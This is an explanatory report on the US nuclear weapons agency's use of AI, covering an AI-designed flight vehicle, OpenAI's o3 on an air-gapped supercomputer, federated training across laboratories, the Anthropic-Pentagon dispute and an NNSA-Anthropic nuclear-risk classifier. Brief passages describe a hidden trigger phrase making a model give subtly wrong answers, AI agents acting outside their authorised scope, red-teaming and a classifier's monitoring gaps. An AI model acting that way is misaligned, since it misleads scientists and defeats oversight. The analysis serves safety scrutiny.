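Two years is about five times as long as five months, not seven. A vehicle that normally costs $1–2 million would cost $100,000–200,000 after a tenfold reduction and about $67,000–133,000 after a fifteenfold one. The officials may have been measuring different things, such as the cost of the printed body in one case and of a whole flight test in another. NNSA didn't say in its announcement whether its figure includes the engineers' time, the supercomputers or the year of work to install the AI model. A fair comparison would spread those costs over all the vehicles that benefit.

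Nobody outside the programme appears to have checked the savings. Turner said the laboratories based the comparison on their own data from similar work. Trade press articles such as 3D Printing Industry's *NNSA Unveils Aires Tide, Its First AI-Designed Flight Vehicle* have repeated the figures without adding new evidence.

It's also unclear how much of the saving is due to AI. Nested printing would have saved time whoever designed the vehicle. Los Alamos has separately flown a 3D-printed titanium vehicle from the same manufacturing operation in New Mexico, and a team member called the flight a leap forward in testing "at low cost and high cadence", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fine-tuning flight testing*. NNSA could separate the effect of AI from that of printing by having a team of engineers design a vehicle to the same requirements without the AI model, printing both designs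 on the same machine and comparing the hours, costs and flight results.

NNSA presents Aires Tide as the first tangible result of the Genesis Mission, but the team started work in October 2025, a month before the programme began. Turner said one of the main difficulties was sharing design files between sites, which a common platform could improve. He also told SIGNAL Media that the team had put AI-based design "into production", though Sandia describes the vehicle as a concept demonstrator that is not for production.

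The project is still a useful demonstration that engineers can connect a general-purpose AI model to serious simulation tools and get a vehicle they can build and fly. The result doesn't easily apply to the nuclear part of a warhead, because the laboratories can't fly or explode that part to check the simulations.

### NNSA's plans for new weapons

Williams hopes that similar methods will speed up weapons development. He wrote that NNSA's leaders want to complete planned warhead upgrades faster and to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those in current plans.

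NNSA (2025) published a request for information, *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security*, on 1 December 2025, one week after the President's order launching the Genesis Mission. The agency asked companies how it could develop and run AI on classified systems, prepare data for training and set up partnerships. One purpose was to streamline nuclear weapons development, according to ExecutiveGov's *NNSA Requests Industry Feedback on AI Capabilities for National Security*. Companies had until 23 January 2026 to reply. Such a request doesn't commit the agency to buying anything.

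NNSA's weapons office has also paid for a $10 million trial of AI on Amazon's classified cloud service, as FedScoop reported. This is one of the few public figures for spending on AI in weapons work. The larger amounts in the 2027 budget request cover AI along with much else. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), which he gave to a House subcommittee in April, Williams asked for:

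- $910 million for Advanced Simulation and Computing, which pays for the supercomputers and the simulations used to design and certify warheads;
- $1.5 billion for Assessment Science, which runs experiments, including subcritical ones;
- $914 million for fusion experiments, including those at the National Ignition Facility;
- $499 million for a programme called Rapid and Advanced Capabilities, which designs and demonstrates new weapon systems.

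The last of these would grow fastest, though from a small base. Congress gave the offices that now form the programme $305 million the year before, according to *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026). NNSA wants to demonstrate a new system within two years and deliver a usable weapon within another two, if Congress authorises it. By comparison, NNSA expects to start producing the W93 in the mid-2030s.

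Liang also found hints of three new weapon designs in a separate $100 million budget line. One is an air-delivered weapon, probably for destroying deeply buried targets, and another may be a future submarine warhead. The third may be the WXX, which the previous year's budget request linked to new re-entry systems. Liang doesn't connect AI with any particular design. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of the two defence bills that congressional committees have approved would authorise up to two new or modified nuclear weapons with their delivery vehicles.

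Faster design won't be enough to meet these deadlines. Wallin said warheads take much longer to produce than they did in the Cold War, when the factories were running and the country regularly updated its stockpile. NNSA has since invested more in science than in production, and the rebuilt factories are still coming into operation. If a plant can't make enough plutonium parts, a better design will have to wait. NNSA therefore wants to use AI to connect design with production, for example so that designers learn at once when a part is hard to make. Scientific American placed this goal towards the "scarier end" of the Genesis Mission's national-security uses, because it could speed up work on modernised weapons.

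### The arms-race objection

One argument against faster weapons design concerns how rivals would respond. If the United States can field a new kind of warhead in four years, Russian and Chinese planners have less time to respond once they learn of it. They may start building a response before they know what the United States will make, and American planners may then treat that response as a reason to go faster. Secrecy makes this worse, because a government that can't see how well its rival's AI works may assume that it works very well.

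Williams rejects the comparison with the Cold War, writing that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China rather than an arms race. In his view, the ability to produce tailored weapons quickly discourages rivals from introducing new ones, since they would gain only a brief advantage. He also told Congress that Russia was already developing several exotic weapons and that China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If Russia and China are expanding for their own reasons, American restraint on AI might not slow them.

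The argument is most convincing for an ability the United States holds in reserve. A country that could build a new warhead quickly might feel able to keep fewer types in its stockpile. But Williams wants new weapons as well as the ability to make them, and a rival would have trouble telling preparation from the early stages of a build-up, even if the competition is called a capabilities race. There is no direct evidence yet of how either country has reacted to NNSA's use of AI, so both sides of this dispute rely on general theories of deterrence.

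The second part of the objection is that speed weakens checks. A team with two years to demonstrate a weapon has less time to run experiments and to argue with a red team about the results. Williams told the House subcommittee that NNSA would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on production. That doesn't mean the agency intends to neglect the science, as its budget request includes large sums for experiments. However, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would authorise less than NNSA requested for Assessment Science.

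Some of the equipment for these checks is also ageing. NNSA's main experimental facilities were 20 years old on average in 2022, according to GAO. A review that year warned that without more investment, the agency might lack an experimental or simulation capability it needed between 2035 and 2040. NNSA has since identified 46 investments in its scientific facilities, though many are in the early stages of planning. Surrogates would let laboratories examine more designs in that period, so demand for experiments could grow faster than the capacity to run them.

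NNSA responds that people remain responsible. Williams wrote that AI can support but never replace expert judgement, and he distinguished designing weapons from deciding to use them. For Aires Tide, engineers chose the final design and checked it against the requirements. These steps guard against a design that doesn't do what the engineers asked, but they guard less well against an error in the simulations, because the engineers rely on the same simulations when they choose.

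How far a new design departs from tested ones therefore matters more than who approves it. The W87-1, a planned warhead for land-based missiles, is based on nuclear components that the United States tested before 1992, which limits how wrong the simulations can be. An AI model searching thousands of options may give its highest scores to designs for which there are no test data, where the uncertainty (U) is largest. If the laboratories couldn't reduce that uncertainty with smaller experiments, they might have to ask for an explosive test. Some members of Congress raised the country's testing policy at hearings in April and May. NNSA could avoid needing a test by restricting AI-generated designs to the range that past tests cover, but that might rule out some of the new weapons it wants.

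## Running commercial AI models on classified computers

The commercial AI model that helped design the Aires Tide test vehicle ran on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Most customers of commercial models send their questions over the internet to the company's computers. A weapons laboratory can't do that with secret data, so it needs a copy of the model on its own machines.

### How OpenAI's model reached Venado

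In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply the national laboratories with its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where scientists from all three weapons laboratories could use it. Los Alamos had always planned to move the machine to a classified network, according to the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025).

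A language model consists mainly of its parameters, which people can carry on a storage device. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the parameters of a newer model, o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of o3, but a Meta model with 70 billion parameters would fit on a portable drive, since it takes up about 130 gigabytes, according to Sandia's Max Carlson in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (2026).

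Scientists first used o3 for general research. By late August, Venado was on the classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said its uses would include studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Moving Venado to that network cut off several unclassified projects. Partly for that reason, Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science.

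Staff type questions to the model from their desktop computers, as they would with a public chatbot. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". This dependence suggests the model is useful, but it is also a reason to measure how often the model is wrong. Los Alamos gave no error rates when it announced the installation.

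### Refusals and updates

OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review" of nuclear uses and said its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. The researchers need clearances because they can't judge a use of the model without knowing what the scientists want to do with it.

Such advice can cover which questions the model should refuse. Companies train their models to decline dangerous requests, and often add separate software that screens questions and answers. A weapons laboratory needs different settings from those used for the public. A metallurgist at Los Alamos has good reason to ask how plutonium behaves under pressure, but probably has no reason to ask how to make a virus more infectious. Keeping all the public refusals would make the model useless for much of the laboratory's work, but removing them all would let any member of staff get help with weapons outside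 their job.

OpenAI and Los Alamos didn't explain in their announcements how they had configured o3's refusals. OpenAI was more specific about its later agreement with the Pentagon, saying in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national-security work. DOE's terms may be different.

Updating the models is harder than delivering them the first time. The January agreement named o1, but by the time the briefcases arrived four months later, OpenAI had a newer model to put in them. Installing the commercial model on Venado took most of a year. If every replacement took that long, the laboratories would always be using an old model. In the Idaho trial of AI-drafted safety analyses, an old model made an error that two newer ones avoided.

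One advantage of an old model is that staff get to know its weaknesses. When the laboratory replaces it, those lessons may no longer apply. Staff could reduce this problem by testing every new version on the same set of questions with known answers, and by keeping the old version available until the new one does at least as well.

### What an air gap prevents

Venado is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. Secret measurements that a scientist pastes into a question stay within the laboratories' closed system, so OpenAI can't read them or use them to train its next model. OpenAI also can't remotely alter the model on Venado or switch it off.

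The air gap is less reliable against spies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that classified weapons networks "are not immune to cyberattacks", even when air-gapped. Someone has to carry in new data and software, and could carry in something malicious too. CSIS also worries about the less protected computers around the secret network, including those that staff use to prepare data and train models. A hacker might break into one of these to steal a company's AI, and officials might mistake the theft for an attack on nuclear systems and respond much more forcefully than they would to a theft.

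An air gap does not make a model's answers more accurate. It may make errors last longer, because the company can't see where its model is failing and the model can't look up newer information online.

An air gap doesn't stop insiders from misusing a model. On an ordinary commercial service, the company can watch for suspicious requests and close an account. Behind an air gap, the laboratory has to keep its own records of what people ask and have someone review them. It also has to enforce "need to know", the rule that even people with clearances should see only the secrets their work requires. If a model can search the files of two weapons projects, the software can check a user's permissions before it opens a file. But if the laboratory has trained the model on both projects' files, the secrets are in its parameters, where file permissions can't restrict access to them.

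Finally, any flaw in the model is copied onto the classified computer with it. Someone could train a model to behave normally until it is given a particular phrase, then give subtly wrong answers. Testers would be unlikely to find the flaw unless they typed that phrase. There is no public evidence that o3 has such a flaw, but the air gap wouldn't reveal or remove one.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. An air gap would keep such an agent off the internet, but the agent could still misuse any files and tools it could reach on the secret network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's August 2026 summary of goals, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, includes evaluating AI's "reliability, safety, and security". It doesn't mention the incidents, so readers can't tell from it whether the laboratory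 changed its practice because of them.

### Training a model in-house

Commercial models are also limited at the weapons laboratories because they weren't trained on the laboratories' private data. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia said in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) that the models "often fall short" on questions about NNSA's work. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in an NNSA office, said the agency needs a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified data.

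Los Alamos has the most ambitious version of this plan. It wants to use its experimental data, including records of weapons tests, to build "frontier-class" models, which would compete with the best commercial ones. The laboratory proposed this in its August summary, where it argues for sustained investment in its work but gives no budget or schedule.

Rajamanickam leads a more modest project that already has a prototype. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore further trained Meta's Llama language models, which Meta lets anyone download. The laboratories control later changes to their versions, but the models still have any flaws from Meta's training.

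The laboratories can't easily share their data with one another, so they used a method called federated learning:

1. Each laboratory starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. It trains its copy on its own data, which changes the parameters.
3. It sends the new parameters, but not the data, to a shared server.
4. The server averages the three sets and sends the result back for another round.

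The usual formula gives more weight to a laboratory with more data:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the three laboratories' values for the same parameter, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the amounts of data they trained on. The server repeats the calculation for every parameter in the model.

Suppose only two laboratories take part. One trains on 300 documents and gets a value of 0.20 for a parameter, and the other trains on 100 and gets 0.40. The new value, weighted by document count, is (300 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.40) ÷ 400 = 0.25. A simple average would be 0.30, which would give each document at the second laboratory three times as much influence as each document at the first. The weighting matters because, as Carlson noted, the three laboratories have unequal amounts of data.

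The server has to average the copies often. If they train separately for too long, they may find different solutions to the same task, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either.

### What the prototype showed

The researchers named the prototype Chandler, after a city in Arizona that they considered a symbolic midpoint between the laboratories. To test the method, they used public scientific papers containing about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and split them three ways. Carlson compared the time this took with the time for ordinary training:

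| Parameters in the model | Ordinary training, all the papers | Sandia alone, a third of the papers | Federated training, all the papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion | 38 hours | 12 hours | Unfinished |

The largest model took less time than the middle one because the team used 64 processors for it instead of four.

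Three laboratories working at once would ideally take a third of the time, or about 7 and 15 hours for the smaller models. The actual runs took longer, partly because the laboratories had to exchange parameters and sometimes queue for a supercomputer, but they were still much faster than training on all the papers in one place.

The researchers chose public papers so they could also compare the quality of the two kinds of model. Carlson's slides from August 2026 give the training times but no quality scores. The prototype therefore shows that the laboratories can train a model together, but not that this model is as good as one trained on all the data in one place or better than o3 at weapons work. The team has also begun using the laboratories' own data. Sandia's initial set has about 150 million tokens, less than a tenth the size of the public set.

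Reliability was also a problem. The server and all the laboratories must stay synchronised, even though each spends most of that time waiting, and a lost connection can stop the run. Carlson recommended looser synchronisation and software that saves its progress so that a failed run can restart. These are ordinary engineering problems, and the team has already solved an earlier one, a shortage of memory.

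### What the parameters may reveal

Sandia Lab News described the prototype as protecting each laboratory's data, which is true in that no laboratory sends its documents to another. But the documents change the parameters, so the parameters contain some information about the documents.

For example, suppose a tiny model multiplies each of two inputs by its own parameter and adds the results to make a prediction. If it trains on a single record with inputs of 3 and 1, the standard method changes the parameters in the same ratio, perhaps by 0.06 and 0.02. Anyone who sees the parameters before and after training can work out that the first input was three times the second. In a real model, thousands of documents affect the same parameters, which makes such reconstruction much harder but not impossible.

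Averaging offers little protection when there are only three participants. The server receives each laboratory's parameters before averaging them, and the laboratories can also work backwards from the result. If a simple average is 0.30 and Sandia's value was 0.20, Sandia can calculate that the other two values add up to 0.70.

The finished model could also repeat passages it has memorised. Sandia Lab News reported that the team would keep researching how to prevent this. Until that work succeeds, the safest policy is to give the parameters the same protection as the most secret document used in training. The laboratories have signed a memorandum of understanding on managing data and transferring parameters.

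### Anthropic's two limits

A laboratory that runs a commercial model on an air-gapped computer controls the machine, but the model's developer has already influenced what the model will and won't do. The Pentagon and Anthropic have spent much of 2026 in court over this kind of influence.

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a special government policy. That September, it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon would attack without a human decision. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

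On 27 February 2026, the President ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government has historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The Pentagon issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each one in a different court.

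| Law behind the designation | Court | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal district court in northern California | Judge Rita Lin blocked it temporarily on 26 March and ruled it illegal on 27 August |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Three judges upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September; Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

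Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also rejected the claim that the company might interfere with Claude after delivery, finding that it had no "backdoor" access to models in national-security systems. She considered Claude no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

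The appeals court considered what Anthropic might do to Claude before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised work, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what the company does, not its reasons.

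Both courts could be right about the technology, because Anthropic can't reach a copy of Claude on an air-gapped computer but can train new restrictions into the next version. A customer can test that version and keep the old one if the new one refuses legitimate work. Testing would catch open refusals more reliably than hidden changes, but hidden changes are a risk with every company's models, including the one on Venado.

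On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse argued that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

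The dispute had some effect on DOE early on, when Anthropic disappeared from the department's list of Genesis Mission collaborators. The September ruling is narrower than the President's order. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The weapons laboratories belong to DOE, so the ruling doesn't automatically apply to them. However, laboratory staff working on a Pentagon project might have to avoid Claude, and a laboratory could find it simpler to avoid Claude altogether than to keep Pentagon projects separate from its other work.

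### The vendor clauses in NSPM-11

The President issued new rules on AI for national-security agencies on 5 June 2026, while both cases were in progress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to use contracts "or other means" to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system their staff depend on. Companies also may not make material changes without the government's knowledge and approval.

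The case for this clause is that a laboratory shouldn't lose an important tool halfway through its yearly warhead assessment because the supplier changes its policy or owner. Air-gapped copies already meet most of the requirement. The clause could do more for cloud services, such as the classified Amazon service where NNSA's weapons office has tried AI.

One objection to the clause is that the company may discover a dangerous fault first, perhaps from another customer's report, and might then be unable to switch the model off quickly. A contract could address this by requiring the company to report faults immediately and letting the laboratory decide whether to stop using the model.

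The clause is also unclear about whether training a model to decline certain work counts as preventing its use. If it does, the clause would forbid the two limits that Anthropic kept, and possibly the safeguards that OpenAI refuses to remove. Supporters of that reading can argue that elected officials and courts, not companies, should decide how the government uses its tools. Opponents may doubt that the official safeguards are strong enough. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. For anyone who shares that concern, a company's refusal to help with mass surveillance is a useful extra check.

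NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report it to two of the President's assistants within 30 days.

Companies might ignore the ban on disabling systems if there were no penalty, and the word "repeatedly" should protect a company that makes one mistake. The government could also use the clause against a supplier that helped with unlawful surveillance, which the memorandum prohibits. But the memorandum doesn't define a pattern of conduct, and its policies cover matters such as "ideological bias". An official could use such broad wording to punish a company for its opinions, as Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic.

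Ending a contract could also harm the laboratories. The memorandum criticises dependence on single vendors, but excluding a company leaves agencies with fewer alternatives. Installing a new model on a classified supercomputer could take most of a year, as it did on Venado, so a laboratory with a one-year waiver would have only a few weeks or months to test the replacement before losing the old model.

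## Testing AI models for nuclear-weapons knowledge and detecting proliferation

The weapons laboratories want the models on their classified computers to be good at nuclear-weapons science. But in April 2024, NNSA experts began testing whether Anthropic's publicly available Claude models would help someone develop a weapon. DOE also wants AI to help find other countries' hidden weapons programmes.

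### Information that is secret from the start

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, some information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a student who has never seen a government document. The Act calls this information Restricted Data, and lawyers call the rule "born secret". Most government secrets, by contrast, become secret when an official classifies them. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a paper by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, argues that the born-secret rule may well cover what an AI model writes.

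A person who communicates Restricted Data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The government can also ask a court to prevent a disclosure. It did so in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had based on interviews and public information. The government argued that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the doctrine.

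The case is relevant to AI because a language model also combines information from many public sources. But officials seem to have rarely applied the rule to private work. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has reported at least two cases in which the government classified privately developed information, both involving lasers used to separate isotopes. Restricted Data can also remain legally classified after it becomes public. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, officials declassify such data once they determine that publishing it would pose no "undue risk" to defence and security.

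All this makes it hard for a company to test its own model. Staff without security clearances can't reliably tell a workable weapon design from one that only looks plausible, and if the design is workable, they may have produced Restricted Data. Government experts could tell the difference, but the government can't give the company an answer key. Even marking the model's answers right or wrong would be a problem, because marking an answer correct would confirm a secret.

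Companies may also have a legal reason not to investigate their models' nuclear risks too closely. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk could help the government show that the developer had "reason to believe" its model was dangerous. If so, a developer that investigates and honestly reports the risk could be worse off in court than one that never checks.

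The legal risk may be greatest for models that people can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter the answers, so perhaps only a dangerous answer would be Restricted Data. Filters are much harder to enforce on a downloaded model, and the company can't recall the copies. Zhang and Henderson argue that the parameters of such a model might themselves be "born secret" if people can extract weapons information from them.

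### How NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier

NNSA and Anthropic worked together without exchanging secrets. NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a top-secret computing environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its experts "red-teamed" the models, meaning they tried to make them misbehave.

After a year of this, the two sides began building a classifier, software that sorts conversations into categories in much the same way as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic made the project public in August 2025 and described the process:

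1. NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon and not about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that it could share with the company.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, based on examples from NNSA.
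4. The classifier labelled the prompts, and NNSA checked whether the labels were right.
5. Anthropic revised the classifier using NNSA's comments, and the two sides repeated the test.

The artificial prompts solved a privacy problem as well as a secrecy problem, because Anthropic didn't have to show the government its customers' conversations.

The classifier would flag a worrying question even if Claude's answer were useless, so it doesn't measure what Claude knows. NNSA's red team could measure the model's knowledge, but Anthropic didn't report what the team found.

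### What the test results mean

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

Anthropic didn't say how many of the prompts were concerning, but the three percentages are enough to work it out. If p is the share that were concerning, then:

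0.948p + 1 × (1 − p) = 0.962

This gives p = 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%. For a test of 300 prompts, the results would be roughly as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Concerning prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. A classifier that flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81. Concerning conversations are also rare in real use, so even a low false-alarm rate could mean that most flags are wrong, as with the emergency alerts around DOE sites.

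Anthropic also revised the classifier between rounds of testing, and it didn't say whether the published figures come from prompts it had kept aside. If the developers had already seen the classifier's mistakes on the same prompts, the figures would overstate its accuracy.

The test shows that the classifier can usually reproduce NNSA's judgement on clear examples, which means NNSA's list gave uncleared staff enough information to build a working classifier. But artificial prompts can't show how often it would catch a determined person trying to look harmless.

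### Experience in use

Anthropic has run the classifier on some real Claude traffic, which it described as "more complex and surprising" than the test data. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly identified them as harmless.

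The classifier also caught some concerning prompts in real use. Anthropic gives the example of its own testers, who were trying to provoke Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test because the testers hadn't written their prompts to test the classifier. However, their prompts were "deliberately concerning", and someone with a real plan might be more careful.

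Anthropic concluded that the classifier performed well, but it didn't give the number of correct flags, false alarms or known misses, or the percentage of traffic that the classifier monitors. If the classifier monitored 10% of traffic and detected 94.8% of the concerning conversations in it, it would catch only about 9.5% of all concerning conversations.

### Who else has an arrangement, and who is responsible

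Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No other developer appears to have announced a nuclear classifier built with NNSA, though some may have private arrangements.

Several AI developers have agreed to broader government testing. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so evaluators can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

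The agreements allow classified testing, and experts from other agencies can take part. NNSA could therefore test a Google or xAI model for nuclear knowledge through CAISI. But NIST didn't mention nuclear weapons in its announcement, so it's unclear whether NNSA has done this.

Responsibility for these tests used to be clearer. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, gave DOE 120 days to seek to develop rapid, systematic tests of nuclear and radiological risks from AI models. NNSA was to lead the testing for the whole government, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). The R Street Institute, a think tank, noted that the work included classified and unclassified tests. DOE also had to report to the President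 every year on the nuclear risks of AI, while NIST handled voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, AIP reported.

President Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11 in June 2026. The published text includes no specific duty to test AI models for nuclear knowledge. The Secretary of Energy and other officials must form partnerships with AI companies, which may include joint red-team exercises, but the stated purpose is to protect American AI from threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. The President also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain a testing duty.

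NNSA can presumably keep testing models when their developers agree. The future of its work with Anthropic is less certain, because in February 2026 the President told agencies to stop using the company's products. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge isn't quite the same as using it, but an official might have been reluctant to rely on that distinction.

### Is the testing worthwhile?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Gault (2025) examined the classifier for WIRED in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, and the AI Now Institute has summarised Khlaaf's criticism on its website.

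Khlaaf is probably right that a model can't repeat a secret measurement that wasn't in its training data. But the *Progressive* case was about public facts that became sensitive when someone combined them. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976, and the government classified his work. A model might combine public information in this way for someone who knows less physics. Zhang and Henderson also worry that AI systems that can do research by themselves might reconstruct secrets by using other software.

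The best argument for government testing is that NNSA is better placed than almost anyone to find out whether today's models can do any of this. A company can hire physicists, but it can't compare its model's answers with the records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests. Experts at a February 2026 meeting also said that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations, and that policymakers often don't understand the models well enough to write precise rules, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The arrangement helps with this problem too.

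But outsiders can't check NNSA's work. If its experts asked the wrong questions and therefore concluded that a model was safe, no university researcher could point out the mistake. The Federation makes a similar criticism of a June 2026 executive order on testing models' cyber abilities. According to its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency has authority both to set the classified standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside validation.

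The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. One of them could repeat a sample of NNSA's tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge, provided its staff had clearance for Restricted Data. The weapons laboratories have more relevant expertise, but they work for NNSA, so they would be less independent.

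NNSA is also a customer of the industry whose products it tests. It has asked companies for AI that it could run on classified systems, and it has authorised its first cloud service for secret and restricted data, which it set up with Amazon. Williams, the head of NNSA, said at an Amazon event that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI and has to keep up with industry, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

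An agency that badly wants a company's next model may hesitate to report that the model is dangerous. The company may feel unable to refuse a test if it hopes for a contract. No public evidence shows that either has happened. NNSA could reduce the risk by keeping its testers separate from its buyers, and by publishing which models it has tested and whether the developers fixed the problems it found. It could do both without revealing any test questions or answers.

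Testing AI models can at best limit access to information, and building a bomb also takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if many people can eventually use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps put more effort into the later stages of bomb-making. Controls on nuclear material would still work against someone who used a downloaded model that no company was monitoring.

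### Finding hidden weapons programmes

A government that builds a secret weapons plant has to put up buildings, buy equipment and use energy. These activities can leave traces in satellite images, trade records or sensor readings, but most traces also have innocent explanations. In its Genesis Mission challenges, DOE proposes an AI system that would search such data for suspicious patterns and give analysts packages of evidence with confidence scores.

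A system that combines several kinds of data to detect proliferation would typically use one model to pick out objects in images, another to extract names and purchases from text, and a third to look for unusual sensor readings. It would then link results that concern the same place and period. The main difficulty is judging how strong the combined evidence is.

One standard method is to multiply odds. Suppose one in 10,000 industrial sites hides weapons work, so the odds for any given site are 1 to 9,999. The system finds three clues at one site, each of which is more common at weapons sites than at ordinary ones:

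| Clue (invented numbers) | How many times as common at weapons sites | Probability of weapons work so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layout of the buildings in a satellite image | 50 | 0.5% |
| A report of unusual equipment purchases | 20 | 9% |
| Heat readings | 10 | 50% |

Together the clues multiply the odds by 50 × 20 × 10 = 10,000, which makes them about even. No single clue would have raised the odds nearly as much, which is the main reason to combine different types of data.

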